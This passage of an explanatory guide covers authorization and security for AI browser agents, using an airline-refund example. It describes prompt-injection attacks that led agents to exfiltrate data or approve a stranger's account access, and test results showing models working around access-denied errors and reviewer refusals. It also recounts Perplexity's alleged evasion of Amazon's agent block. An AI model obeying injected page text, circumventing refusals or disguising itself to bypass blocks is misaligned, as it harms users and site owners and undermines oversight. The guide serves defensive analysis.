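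No outside application needs access to Maya's accounts for her refund, so her envelope for access grants is the empty set. If a page offers faster refunds to people who connect their mailbox to a claims company, the agent has no authority to accept. Her other actions need a different tuple. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe an action by its operation, resource, recipient, quantity and purpose, among other fields. With a shorter version of that list, the envelope for "get my cancelled flight refunded" might be:

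| Action | Account | Target or recipient | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read | Email | The airline's messages about the cancelled flight | Until the money arrives |
| Read | Airline | The cancelled booking and its claim | Until the money arrives |
| Submit a refund claim | Airline | Maya's own ticket, paid to the original card | Full refund in money; one claim |
| Answer routine questions | Airline | The airline, through its own site | Facts from the booking, about this claim only |

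The bank account isn't in the table because Maya didn't make clear whether the agent may look there. If she says it may, the table will need a row for the account.

Maya's five words leave out most of these details, including the airline, the booking and the card. Hossen's gate accepts only details that the user has stated, so it would reject even the refund claim until she restated her request more fully. It would also reject a legitimate webhook address that appeared only on the page. This is safe, but it could be tiresome. Hossen's tests don't show how tiresome, because every webhook address in the guides was the attacker's.

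Maya is unlikely to fill in the table herself. Software could derive the envelope from her request before opening any page. Hossen's software does this for two fixed forms of sentence and returns an empty envelope for everything else. A program that handled ordinary speech would make mistakes, either blocking something the user wanted or allowing something the user didn't. The airline is well placed to enforce an envelope, but it would have trouble writing one because it never saw Maya's request. To enforce one, it would have to know that an agent was using her session and receive the envelope through a channel that no web page could alter. A company that runs agents on its own applications can arrange all this, but Maya's airline can't do it alone.

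As a reasonable compromise, the agent's software could draft the envelope from Maya's request and look up missing details only in records that outsiders can't edit, such as her airline account. Her mailbox doesn't qualify, because anyone can send her a convincing cancellation notice with a link to a fake refund site. The agent can learn from an email which airline to check, then get the booking details from the airline's real site. If it finds two cancelled flights, it should ask which one she means. This gives up some of the gate's protection, which comes from fixing the envelope before any page loads, but strangers still can't choose the recipient or account.

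Even a correct envelope protects only the routes where something checks the agent's actions against it. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent whose permission prompts guard a graphical dialog but not an equivalent typed command that reaches the same data. Similarly, Maya's agent might find that the refund form accepts only her original card, then ask an employee in the live chat to send the money elsewhere. Any check on refunds has to cover the chat as well as the form.

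### Carrying text from one site to another

A browser's same-origin policy prevents a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another unless the other site allows it. This lets Maya keep her bank open in one tab while she visits a dubious website in another. A browser agent can get around the policy by reading one page and acting on the other.

In January and February 2026, two University of Washington researchers tested how seven products handled the same-origin policy. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) covers Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. The researchers built test pages, some with embedded content from a second site, and asked each agent to summarize the pages, type into them or follow instructions written on them.

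Atlas in its Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could all read the content embedded from the other site and type into pages, so an agent could read private information on one site and enter it into an attacker's form on another. A malicious advertisement inside Maya's webmail might obtain her messages this way. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft on Atlas, both from an embedded page and from the page around it. They found that the other three had the necessary access, but they had no working injection for them and hadn't set out to develop sophisticated ones.

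OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The objection has some merit, because the researchers tested obedience by asking the agent to do what the page instructed, which real users seldom do. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused even then. But the researchers' main concern was what protects the user if the model is fooled. An ordinary browser keeps sites separate whether or not anyone recognizes a trick, while in these four products that separation depended on the model refusing the page's instructions.

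The products with weaker agents were safer. Firefox gave its model the text of the main page, without embedded content, and only after the user pressed a button to summarize it. Copilot could read several tabs from different sites but couldn't act on any of them. By contrast, Claude could run its own code inside web pages, and both Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the screen showed as dots. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that even fairly savvy users shouldn't trust these agents with a browser that holds their credentials. Some details will have changed since those tests.

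The researchers also found that some agents mixed up information from different sites in their memory. An agent might recognize a fake bank page when it visits, but weeks later give Maya the phone number from that page because it has lost track of where the number came from. This can happen even if no instruction fools the model. So when an agent stores something from a page, it should also store the source.

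Information can also cross between sites without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing products often violated the same-origin policy during ordinary use as well as under attack. They built a safeguard for BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, and report that it enforced the policy while leaving the agent useful and only slightly slower. But users want some information to cross. Maya's agent may need to take a flight number from her email to the airline's site, which a blanket ban would prevent. The envelope allows this because the task requires the airline to receive the number, but it gives the agent no reason to send the same email to an advertiser.

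### How often injections succeed now

Newer models are much harder to trick. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, covering coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the posts in 52% of samples and Astra in none.

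Astra did even better on OpenAI's internal injection test, resisting 99.79% of attacks in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Those attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injections. A model should do well against an attacker it was trained against, so the Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

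Anthropic reports even lower rates. Claude Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.8% against Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these numbers aren't enough to conclude that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The risk in the browser test may not be zero either, because if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of around 2% could still produce no successful attacks.

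An attacker who can try many times is much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a single attack through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one worked was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Current models do far better, but someone who can email thousands of people, or post on a page that thousands of agents will read, still gets many attempts with little effort. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the subject, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark includes successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

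It's also unclear how well these tests cover Hossen's kind of attack. Gray Swan's scenarios involve outcomes such as data theft, destroyed files and unauthorized payments, which a model can learn to treat as suspicious. Hossen's notes looked like ordinary office procedure and contained no instruction to abandon the task. Newer models may well resist such notes, but Hossen didn't test any.

### Directions for the task and attempts to widen it

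Since some deceptive text will get past the model, the agent needs a rule that works even when it doesn't notice anything suspicious. It can compare the action an instruction calls for with the envelope. An instruction to enter the booking reference, attach the cancellation notice or tell the airline's employee the flight date explains how to make the claim Maya asked for. Paying a processing fee, sending a passport scan or approving an outside application would widen the task beyond what she authorized, and only she can agree to that.

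The agent can follow this rule without deciding whether the writer is honest. The airline might have a good reason to want a passport scan, and it's entitled to set its own procedure and deadlines, but it can't decide for Maya that she will send one. The agent should tell her what the airline wants and why, and make clear that the request is the airline's. If the agent wrote "next step: send your passport", it would repeat the mistake in Hossen's summaries.

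The agent has to check what a button does, whatever its label. A link marked "continue" might lead to the next page of the refund form or to a consent screen for another company. Hossen's agents treated an approval as one more step in a summary because the note described it that way.

False information is harder to handle, because it can mislead the agent into a mistake that its existing permissions allow. Suppose an email that appears to come from the airline says the flight is running after all. Dropping the claim would be within the agent's envelope, but Maya could lose her refund. The agent should check the booking in her airline account and tell her about the discrepancy. A forum post about a shortcut can also be useful, but the agent should confirm it with the airline before relying on it.

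Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, cited by Hossen, argue that attackers can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer of information looks legitimate, and that any rule strict enough to stop them will also stop some transfers people want. So with the envelope, the agent will sometimes have to ask Maya about something harmless.

Maya might also tell the agent, "just do whatever the airline's email says." Hossen's gate would treat that as authorizing nothing, which is too strict if the email only asks her to fill in the refund form, because she has clearly authorized the ordinary steps of a refund. But she probably hasn't read the whole email, and if its last paragraph asks for her bank password, her instruction doesn't cover that.

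## Is the user's permission enough when the website objects?

Maya's agent works on other companies' computers. Her airline may not want an AI agent there, even if it does only what she asked. In a case about an agent that shopped in people's Amazon accounts, US courts have begun to consider how much such an objection matters.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products for a customer logged in to Amazon. The two companies had disagreed about agents before. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) said Perplexity had once used Amazon accounts that it managed itself, then agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

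Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet agent in early August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on August 19. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November.

Perplexity's agent was shopping on Amazon at customers' direction. Amazon objected that the agent entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission and without identifying itself. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argues that the intrusion is just as unlawful even though it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

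Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Violations can be crimes, and victims can also sue. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorization even if customers had given their permission. She found the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The injunction never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

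At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, he also said that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple is the one making the purchase.

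The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Perplexity on August 4. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The court took "whoever" to mean a person and held that the Assistant is a tool, so it had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon. It looked at how the product works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges messages with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

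The court also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the statute, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of aiding a crime merely for asking an agent to buy something. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The judges thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since part of it was that the Assistant might not find a shopper the best price or product.

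### What the ruling left open

The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it judged who would probably win and didn't end the case. The ruling also depends on Comet's design. The court said it wasn't deciding whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers.

This matters for Maya because some agents run in a cloud browser. When an agent uses her own browser, as in Comet, her computer contacts the airline. With a cloud browser, the AI company's computer contacts the airline directly, and the company can't count on the same protection. Her request and airline account could be the same in both cases, and she might not notice which browser the agent was using.

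The court also left other legal claims alone, saying in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, cites the data company hiQ as an example of how much such terms can matter. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn pages was probably not hacking, but the lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

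Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. The ruling was based on the facts then before the judges, so new evidence about how Comet works could still change the outcome.

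Amazon had also begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. It told Muse's users in a popup that access by an unauthorized agent violated terms they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which go into secure storage. Meta had also refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse, so Amazon enforced its objection with a technical block, which doesn't require a court order.

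### Two older cases

Chesney's injunction followed the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures, a rival social network, accessed Facebook users' accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored that data on its servers. Applied to Comet, this rule would let Amazon block the agent even when Amazon's customers had given it permission to use their accounts.

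The Ninth Circuit didn't overrule *Power Ventures*, but observed that the earlier judges had assumed, without discussing it, that Power itself accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without passing through a user's computer first. A company therefore still needs permission from both the user and the website, but only if the company itself accesses the site. A company that runs its agents on its own servers has more reason to worry about this requirement.

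The other case is *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. A police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to search. Department policy forbade searches for that purpose, but the Court held that he hadn't broken the CFAA. It described authorization as a gate that is either up or down, so a person who is allowed to enter doesn't violate the statute by entering for a bad reason.

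In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies do as well. Most of the remaining disagreement about agents is about that question. Maya's password opens the airline's gate, but it isn't clear whether a line in the airline's terms, or a filter that recognizes her agent's software, closes it again.

### Should an agent inherit the user's authorization?

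Wu thinks the location of the computer is a poor basis for the law, since agents are moving to the cloud. He would have courts presume that the agent was acting for the user, and so with her authorization, unless the website showed that a particular access served the AI company's own purposes. If the company behind Maya's agent used her airline session to collect fares for a price database, it could not rely on her authorization.

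Besides agency law, Wu relies on *Van Buren*. He argues that if breaking a rule about the purpose of a search isn't hacking, then breaking a rule about which software to use shouldn't be either. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*. Rimini, a support company, had used automated downloads, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to fetch material its clients were entitled to have. The court held that using a forbidden method to take permitted data didn't break California's hacking law. Wu adds that people need fair warning of what is criminal, and they can't get it if guilt depends on which machine runs the software.

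Wu's rule is hardest to defend when applied to Perplexity's response to the August barrier. He argues that disguising the agent doesn't defeat the presumption, because Amazon blocked the customer's choice of tool but left her login valid. This is a reasonable reading of *Van Buren*, but it assumes an answer to the question in the footnote. A court could equally find that Amazon had lowered a technical gate and Perplexity had bypassed it.

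Amazon made the best argument for websites when it asked for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), it told the court that agents are powerful and potentially destructive, and that site owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" what they do. Wu's test is whether the agent is loyal to its user, but a website has other things to protect, including its other customers. The agents in Hossen's experiments approved a stranger's access because they followed instructions in a note. Their developers weren't pursuing projects of their own, so the presumption would still cover these agents, even though the website would have had good reason to keep them out.

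The site also can't see the user's instructions, so it can't easily tell whether an agent is doing what the user asked or misusing the account. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests reaching its servers and get the rest of the evidence through a lawsuit. That may be enough to decide who pays damages, but evidence from a lawsuit comes far too late to stop a bad transfer.

There are also reasons to distrust the websites. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon may be protecting its advertising revenue, since an agent doesn't look at ads. Wu points out that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. A rule that lets any site make an agent's access a federal offense by objecting to it would give large companies an easy way to block competitors.

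Wu seems right about the hacking statute. A dispute over shopping software is a poor reason to threaten anyone with prison, and websites can protect themselves in other ways. But that doesn't mean they have to serve every agent a customer brings. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks why the law shouldn't back a preference that Amazon stated so clearly. He also expects server operators to claim more than they need, and sees no easy answer.

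One alternative Wu recommends is closing the accounts of customers who break the terms. Amazon's terms allow this, although Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had done it to anyone using the Assistant. If websites can't sue the AI company for hacking, they may put more pressure on the people whose accounts its agents use.

### What the agent should do about an objection

Even if a developer is not liable under the CFAA, its agent still has to decide what to do when a website objects. Maya may lose her airline account, air miles and other bookings because of that decision, so the agent should tell her about an objection before doing anything that could provoke the airline further. How far the agent should also defer to the airline depends on how clearly the airline has refused.

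Many terms that ban bots predate browser agents and were aimed mostly at mass copying. Read literally, a ban on "automated means" might cover a password manager. If an agent treated every such clause as a refusal, it would be useless on much of the web, and Maya would have to fill in the form herself to get money the airline owes her. But she agreed to those terms, and the airline may mean them. If a clause is vague and the site doesn't seem to apply it to ordinary customers' tools, a sensible agent would carry on and mention any risk it knows of. If the terms clearly exclude AI agents, it should tell Maya before it starts and offer to guide her through the form instead.

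Ignoring a block aimed at agents is harder to justify. Suppose the airline's site displays a popup like Amazon's. There are still reasons to continue. Maya's login is valid, the airline may be blocking agents to make refunds tedious, and a customer with a disability might depend on the agent to use the site at all. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". But the agent could continue only by hiding what it is from an airline that has refused to deal with agents, for instance by changing the name its software sends to the site or switching to another network address. Maya can consent to risks to her own account, but she can't agree to this deception on the airline's behalf. The airline's security staff may also mistake the activity for someone breaking into her account.

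So the agent should stop using the blocked route and tell her. It can draft the claim for her to submit, find the airline's phone number, or use a connection the airline has approved. If claims are due that night, it should tell her that first. A customer who needs the agent for accessibility has a strong complaint against the airline, and the agent can help her write it.

An access-denied page may appear because the session has expired, the link is wrong or the server has a fault, rather than because the site objects to agents. Reloading the page once is harmless, and so is returning to the booking through the site's own menu. If the site then offers a login form, the agent can ask Maya to sign in. The agent can use routes the site offers, but it shouldn't try to get around a refusal by trying hidden addresses, borrowing another account or changing its requests until one gets through. A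 page may also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to check for a human, which the user may have to solve in person.

### How often models work around a refusal

OpenAI has tested this kind of restraint in an evaluation called "Respecting Warnings". The model is doing a task in a simulated workplace and has just run into a barrier it should respect, such as an "AccessDenied" error or a content policy restriction. The model fails if it notices the barrier and looks for another way to accomplish the task, against the spirit of the restriction.

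At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training was complete, so Astra's lower rate didn't come from training on it. In a later run, Astra's rate was 17.4%. OpenAI also gave Astra simulated time limits from four minutes to a year, and the rate stayed between 15.0% and 17.2%. More time evidently didn't make the behavior more common, but this result is harder to interpret because Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks when it had a year.

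The share of refusals that Astra ignores in real use may differ from the fifth measured in these tests. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the surrounding safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the model. The tasks also came from professional work, and a model may respond differently to an airline's website.

In a companion test, the refusal came from Auto-review, a second model that OpenAI uses to check risky commands. Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The two tests used different tasks, so their results should be compared with caution, but Auto-review's refusals include an explicit instruction not to try anything similar, which error messages from the environment usually lack. Astra may be better at obeying a refusal that states what is forbidden than at recognizing one in a terse error. Websites could therefore say plainly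 when they are turning away an agent and what the user can do instead.

### How an agent can identify itself

Browsers normally send a line of text called a "user-agent string" with each request to identify the software. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products couldn't use the store, and Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have revealed the Assistant. The string is easy to forge anyway, since a fraudster can copy the name of a respectable agent and an agent can identify itself as an ordinary browser.

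Web Bot Auth, a scheme from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, replaces the bare name with a cryptographic signature. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at a known address on its website. The agent uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the signature's expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A forger can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and a site that receives a signed request can't reuse it to pose as the agent on another site.

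The signature shows which company runs the agent, but not that Maya asked for a refund or that the agent understood her. Signing is simplest for agents that run on the company's own servers. An agent in Maya's browser would need the secret key on her computer, where someone could copy it, or would have to ask the company to sign every request. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning therefore gives the least protection to cloud agents, the ones that can most easily identify themselves.

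Websites have some good reasons to want agents to identify themselves. If they did, an airline could tell an agent from a thief using a stolen cookie, ask for extra confirmation before a large change, or trace a string of bad claims to one faulty product. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines and accept that some won't take part.

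AI companies have an equally practical reason to resist identifying their agents, since an agent with a reliable name is easy to block. Modern Retail (2025) found that Amazon had added rules against two OpenAI programs by name, including the one that fetches web pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* reports Perplexity's argument that an agent has the same permissions as its user, so it wouldn't need to identify itself separately. Customers might also worry that a site that can recognize agents could show those agents higher prices or hide the refund button.

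These fears are reasonable, but they better support limiting what sites may do to identified agents than letting agents pass as people. Some companies are already negotiating terms. Wu describes Shopify's "Agentic Storefronts", which let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems, and a standard from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe that lets shops sell through agents while remaining the seller. Payment networks are also starting to verify that the customer gave the agent its instructions. An airline could offer something similar for refunds, though it has less to gain from making those easy. Until then, an agent should at least identify itself truthfully when a site asks. It has a separate obligation to tell the employees and correspondents it reaches what it is.

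### Who pays for an unwanted transfer?

Disputes over access matter most at a bank, where a mistake can directly cost the user money. Suppose Maya lets her agent look for the refund in her bank account, and it sends $400 to a claims company by mistake.

Regulation E, a US federal rule, limits what customers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50. But a transfer is unauthorized only if another person starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. The rule also doesn't cover transfers by anyone the customer gave access to, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. Under its official commentary, for example, a customer is fully liable if a relative or co-worker she gave access to goes beyond her instructions.

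The bank could say that Maya's agent is in the same position as that relative. It could also say that software isn't a person, so Maya made the transfer herself with a faulty tool. Either way, she would probably bear the loss. The second argument resembles the one that won for Perplexity, since a user who accesses Amazon through an agent might be said to pay through it too. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on the hacking statutes, so its decision doesn't settle who bears the loss, but the reasoning that allows Maya to choose her own tools may also make her liable for what they do.

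She has a better claim if a prompt injection caused the transfer. The commentary to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized when a thief obtains a customer's card or code by fraud and uses it. But here the attacker never obtains her login and only causes her agent to use it. The bank might compare her to a customer who falls for a scam and sends the money herself, a loss that the regulation generally leaves with the customer. The regulation's wording doesn't settle which comparison is right.

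Different rules cap a credit card customer's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The cap doesn't apply when the person using the card had apparent authority, meaning the customer's own conduct made it reasonable to think she had given permission. A card company might argue that she created that impression by letting an agent shop with her saved card.

Maya could try to recover the money from the claims company or from the agent's developer. The developer will point to terms that make her responsible for what its agent does. The Ninth Circuit expressly didn't decide whether Perplexity could avoid tort claims over the Assistant's actions, so suing the developer isn't hopeless. But it would be a slow and expensive way to get back $400. Letting the agent read transactions but not send money would avoid most of this risk.

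## Which actions should wait for the user's confirmation?

A confirmation is a pause in which the user approves or rejects one described action before it takes effect. If the agent had asked for one before sending Maya's $400 to the claims company, she could have stopped the transfer. The agent can use a confirmation to get permission it doesn't have, such as to accept a voucher from the airline. Maya can also use it to catch a mistake in something she authorized, such as a refund claim for the wrong flight. But each confirmation uses up some of the time she hoped to save.

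### Signs that an action needs a pause

An agent has more reason to pause for confirmation when an action is hard to reverse, costs a lot, is visible to other people, binds the user, changes who has access, or rests on a doubtful reading of the request. These signs are all useful, but any of them can mislead.

The agent can't unsend a message telling the airline the flight date, but it doesn't need to ask Maya before sending it. A mail-forwarding rule takes one click to remove, but removing it doesn't bring back the messages a stranger has already received. The agent should therefore consider whether it can undo the effects of a change, not just whether it can reverse the setting.

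Price can also be a poor guide to whether the agent should ask. If Maya writes "book the $900 seat on tomorrow's 9 a.m. flight", she has already decided, and asking again adds little unless the price or time has changed. The agent should ask before accepting a voucher, even though it costs her nothing, because it could lose her the whole fare.

An agent can do more harm by deleting Maya's cancellation notice than by picking her an aisle seat, even though the airline will see the seat choice and nobody else will see the deletion. Maya herself may not discover it until she needs the notice as evidence.

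Many websites treat continued use as acceptance of their terms, so an agent that paused before anything binding might pause on every page. Statements that aren't binding can also hurt the user. If the agent tells the airline's employee that Maya "would probably take half", she'll find it harder to get the full fare.

Logging out a lost phone changes who can get into an account, almost always for the better. Posting a booking reference on a travel forum to ask for advice doesn't change any permissions, but many airlines let anyone with the reference and the passenger's surname open the booking.

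Uncertainty about a request justifies asking the user only if the answer matters. For example, an agent that finds two cancellation notices can open both without asking. A more serious problem is that an agent can be wrong without being unsure. In Hossen's experiments, agents approved a stranger's access to an account as though this were a routine step in writing a summary.

So these properties work better as evidence of how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be than as a checklist.

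### Weighing a prompt against its cost

Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, and L what she loses if the agent takes it anyway. Let q be the chance that she catches the error when the agent asks, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the agent doesn't ask, her expected loss is p × L. If it asks, she fails to catch the error with probability 1 − q, so her expected loss is (1 − q) × p × L, plus c for the interruption. Asking reduces her expected loss by q × p × L and costs her c, so the agent should ask when

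q × p × L > c

Suppose Maya has asked for a hotel near the airport, and the agent finds a nonrefundable room for $40. There is a 3% chance that she doesn't want it, perhaps because the agent has the wrong night. If the agent asks her to confirm, she would notice the error 80% of the time. The interruption costs her $0.50, which is a minute of her time at $30 an hour. The expected saving from asking is 0.8 × 0.03 × $40 = $0.96, which is more than $0.50, so the agent should ask before booking.

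Now suppose the prompt shows only "Complete booking?" and Maya approves it while walking through the terminal. If q, her chance of catching the error, is only 30%, the expected saving falls to 0.3 × 0.03 × $40 = $0.36, which is less than the cost of the prompt. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should ask only if q is above about 42%.

Even when its prompts are bad, the agent should take care with the booking. It could put the date and price in the prompt, which raises q, check the date against Maya's new flight, which lowers p, or choose a refundable room, which lowers L. It should also save its prompts for when they matter, because people pay less attention the more prompts they see. An unnecessary question about a seat can make Maya less likely to read a later one about a payment.

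The formula leaves out two risks of asking. Maya might reject a booking she would have wanted, and the room might sell out while the agent waits. L should be the loss she can't recover, which may be less than the price if she can use the room anyway.

The numbers are rough guesses, but they can help compare cases. If there is a 1% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong option on Maya's refund claim form, and correcting it would cost her $30 in time and trouble, a prompt that catches 80% of errors saves her $0.24 on average, so the agent can go ahead without asking. If the wrong option would also cancel her $300 return flight, the same prompt saves at least $2.40 on average, and the agent should ask.

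### Where a fixed rule works better

In the formula, the person who bears the loss is also the one who is interrupted, but sometimes the loss falls on someone else. Suppose the agent could claim a refund for the friend on Maya's booking, but the friend would then lose a seat on a later flight. If the agent doesn't ask, Maya saves a minute while the friend takes the risk. Asking Maya may not help much, since she may not know what her friend wants. A sensible rule is that the agent leaves the friend's ticket alone until the friend has agreed.

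Some losses can't reasonably be priced. If the agent sends Maya's medical records to the airline to support her claim, she can't get her privacy back. Any dollar figure for L would be made up, and the agent could make up one that favors going ahead. The same is true of sending an accusation in her name or deleting the only copies of family photographs. For actions like these, requiring approval every time is better than having the agent estimate L.

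Fixed rules also protect against bad estimates of p. The agent estimates its own chance of being mistaken, so it will be most confident in some of the cases where a pause would help most. An attacker can exploit this with text that makes a dangerous step look routine. A rule such as "Always ask before changing who can read the mailbox" is harder to defeat this way because it applies however harmless the change looks, although the agent still has to recognize that it is making such a change.

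The disadvantage is that fixed rules produce unnecessary prompts. They should cover fairly few categories, with the formula as a guide for everything else.

### What the developers require now

OpenAI publishes a detailed list of actions that need confirmation, for developers who build agents on its models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers its browser extension. Google describes the rules for auto browse, the agent built into Chrome. The three documents cover different kinds of product, so the comparison is approximate.

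| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | Safe steps; if the original request clearly allows them, also logging in, uploading or moving files, and sharing specified sensitive data | In automatic mode, steps that pass a safety check; in manual mode, very little | Ordinary steps such as moving between pages |
| Needs approval | Payments; deletions; messages and submissions in the user's name; changes to sharing or access; CAPTCHAs; new software; medical-care actions | Changing permission settings; granting authorizations; entering potentially sensitive information | Messages; changes to the user's data; web forms; scheduled events; sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
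| Handed over | The final step of a password change; getting past a security warning or paywall | No separate list, but the user has to do whatever Claude may not | Finalizing a payment; accepting terms of service; creating an account |
| Refused | Sites and actions outside the developer's allow list | Purchases and trades; creating accounts; handling card or ID data; permanent deletions; changing system files | In the version for developers, any action that Google's safety system blocks |

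The companies disagree most about purchases. OpenAI lets an agent complete a payment after the user approves it. Google may ask the user to take over for the final step, and Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use your Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports the same of Spark. Anthropic prohibits purchases in Chrome whatever the user's settings, although on another help page it holds users responsible for purchases Claude makes. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, users could confirm a purchase, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

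The formula helps explain why a company might have its agent leave some actions to the user instead of asking for confirmation. Some risk remains after a prompt because users sometimes approve mistakes. For the $40 room, the remaining expected loss is 0.2 × 0.03 × $40 = $0.24, a small amount to risk to avoid filling in the form. For a $5,000 transfer with the same probabilities, it is $30, and most people would rather spend a minute making the transfer themselves. Leaving large payments to the user therefore makes sense if the user is less likely than the agent to get them wrong. Refusing a $40 booking that the user has read and approved seems too strict, unless Anthropic expects its users to be inattentive or attackers to focus on payments.

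The rules for personal data are harder to reconcile, even within one company. OpenAI's advice to developers allows an agent to share sensitive data without asking again if the user approved that specific use at the start. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent in that app asks immediately before sending such data, even if the user has already approved the task. Asking then lets the user catch changes after the first approval, such as a form that turns out to belong to a different company. The developer rule suits someone who has already named the data and the recipient.

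For most risky actions, OpenAI wants the agent to finish whatever safe work it can and ask just before the risky step. By then the agent can tell Maya the exact amount and recipient instead of asking whether it may "handle payments". OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web page as sending it, so the agent has to ask before it fills in the box instead of waiting until it is ready to press "Submit". This is sensible because a web page can read text as someone types it.

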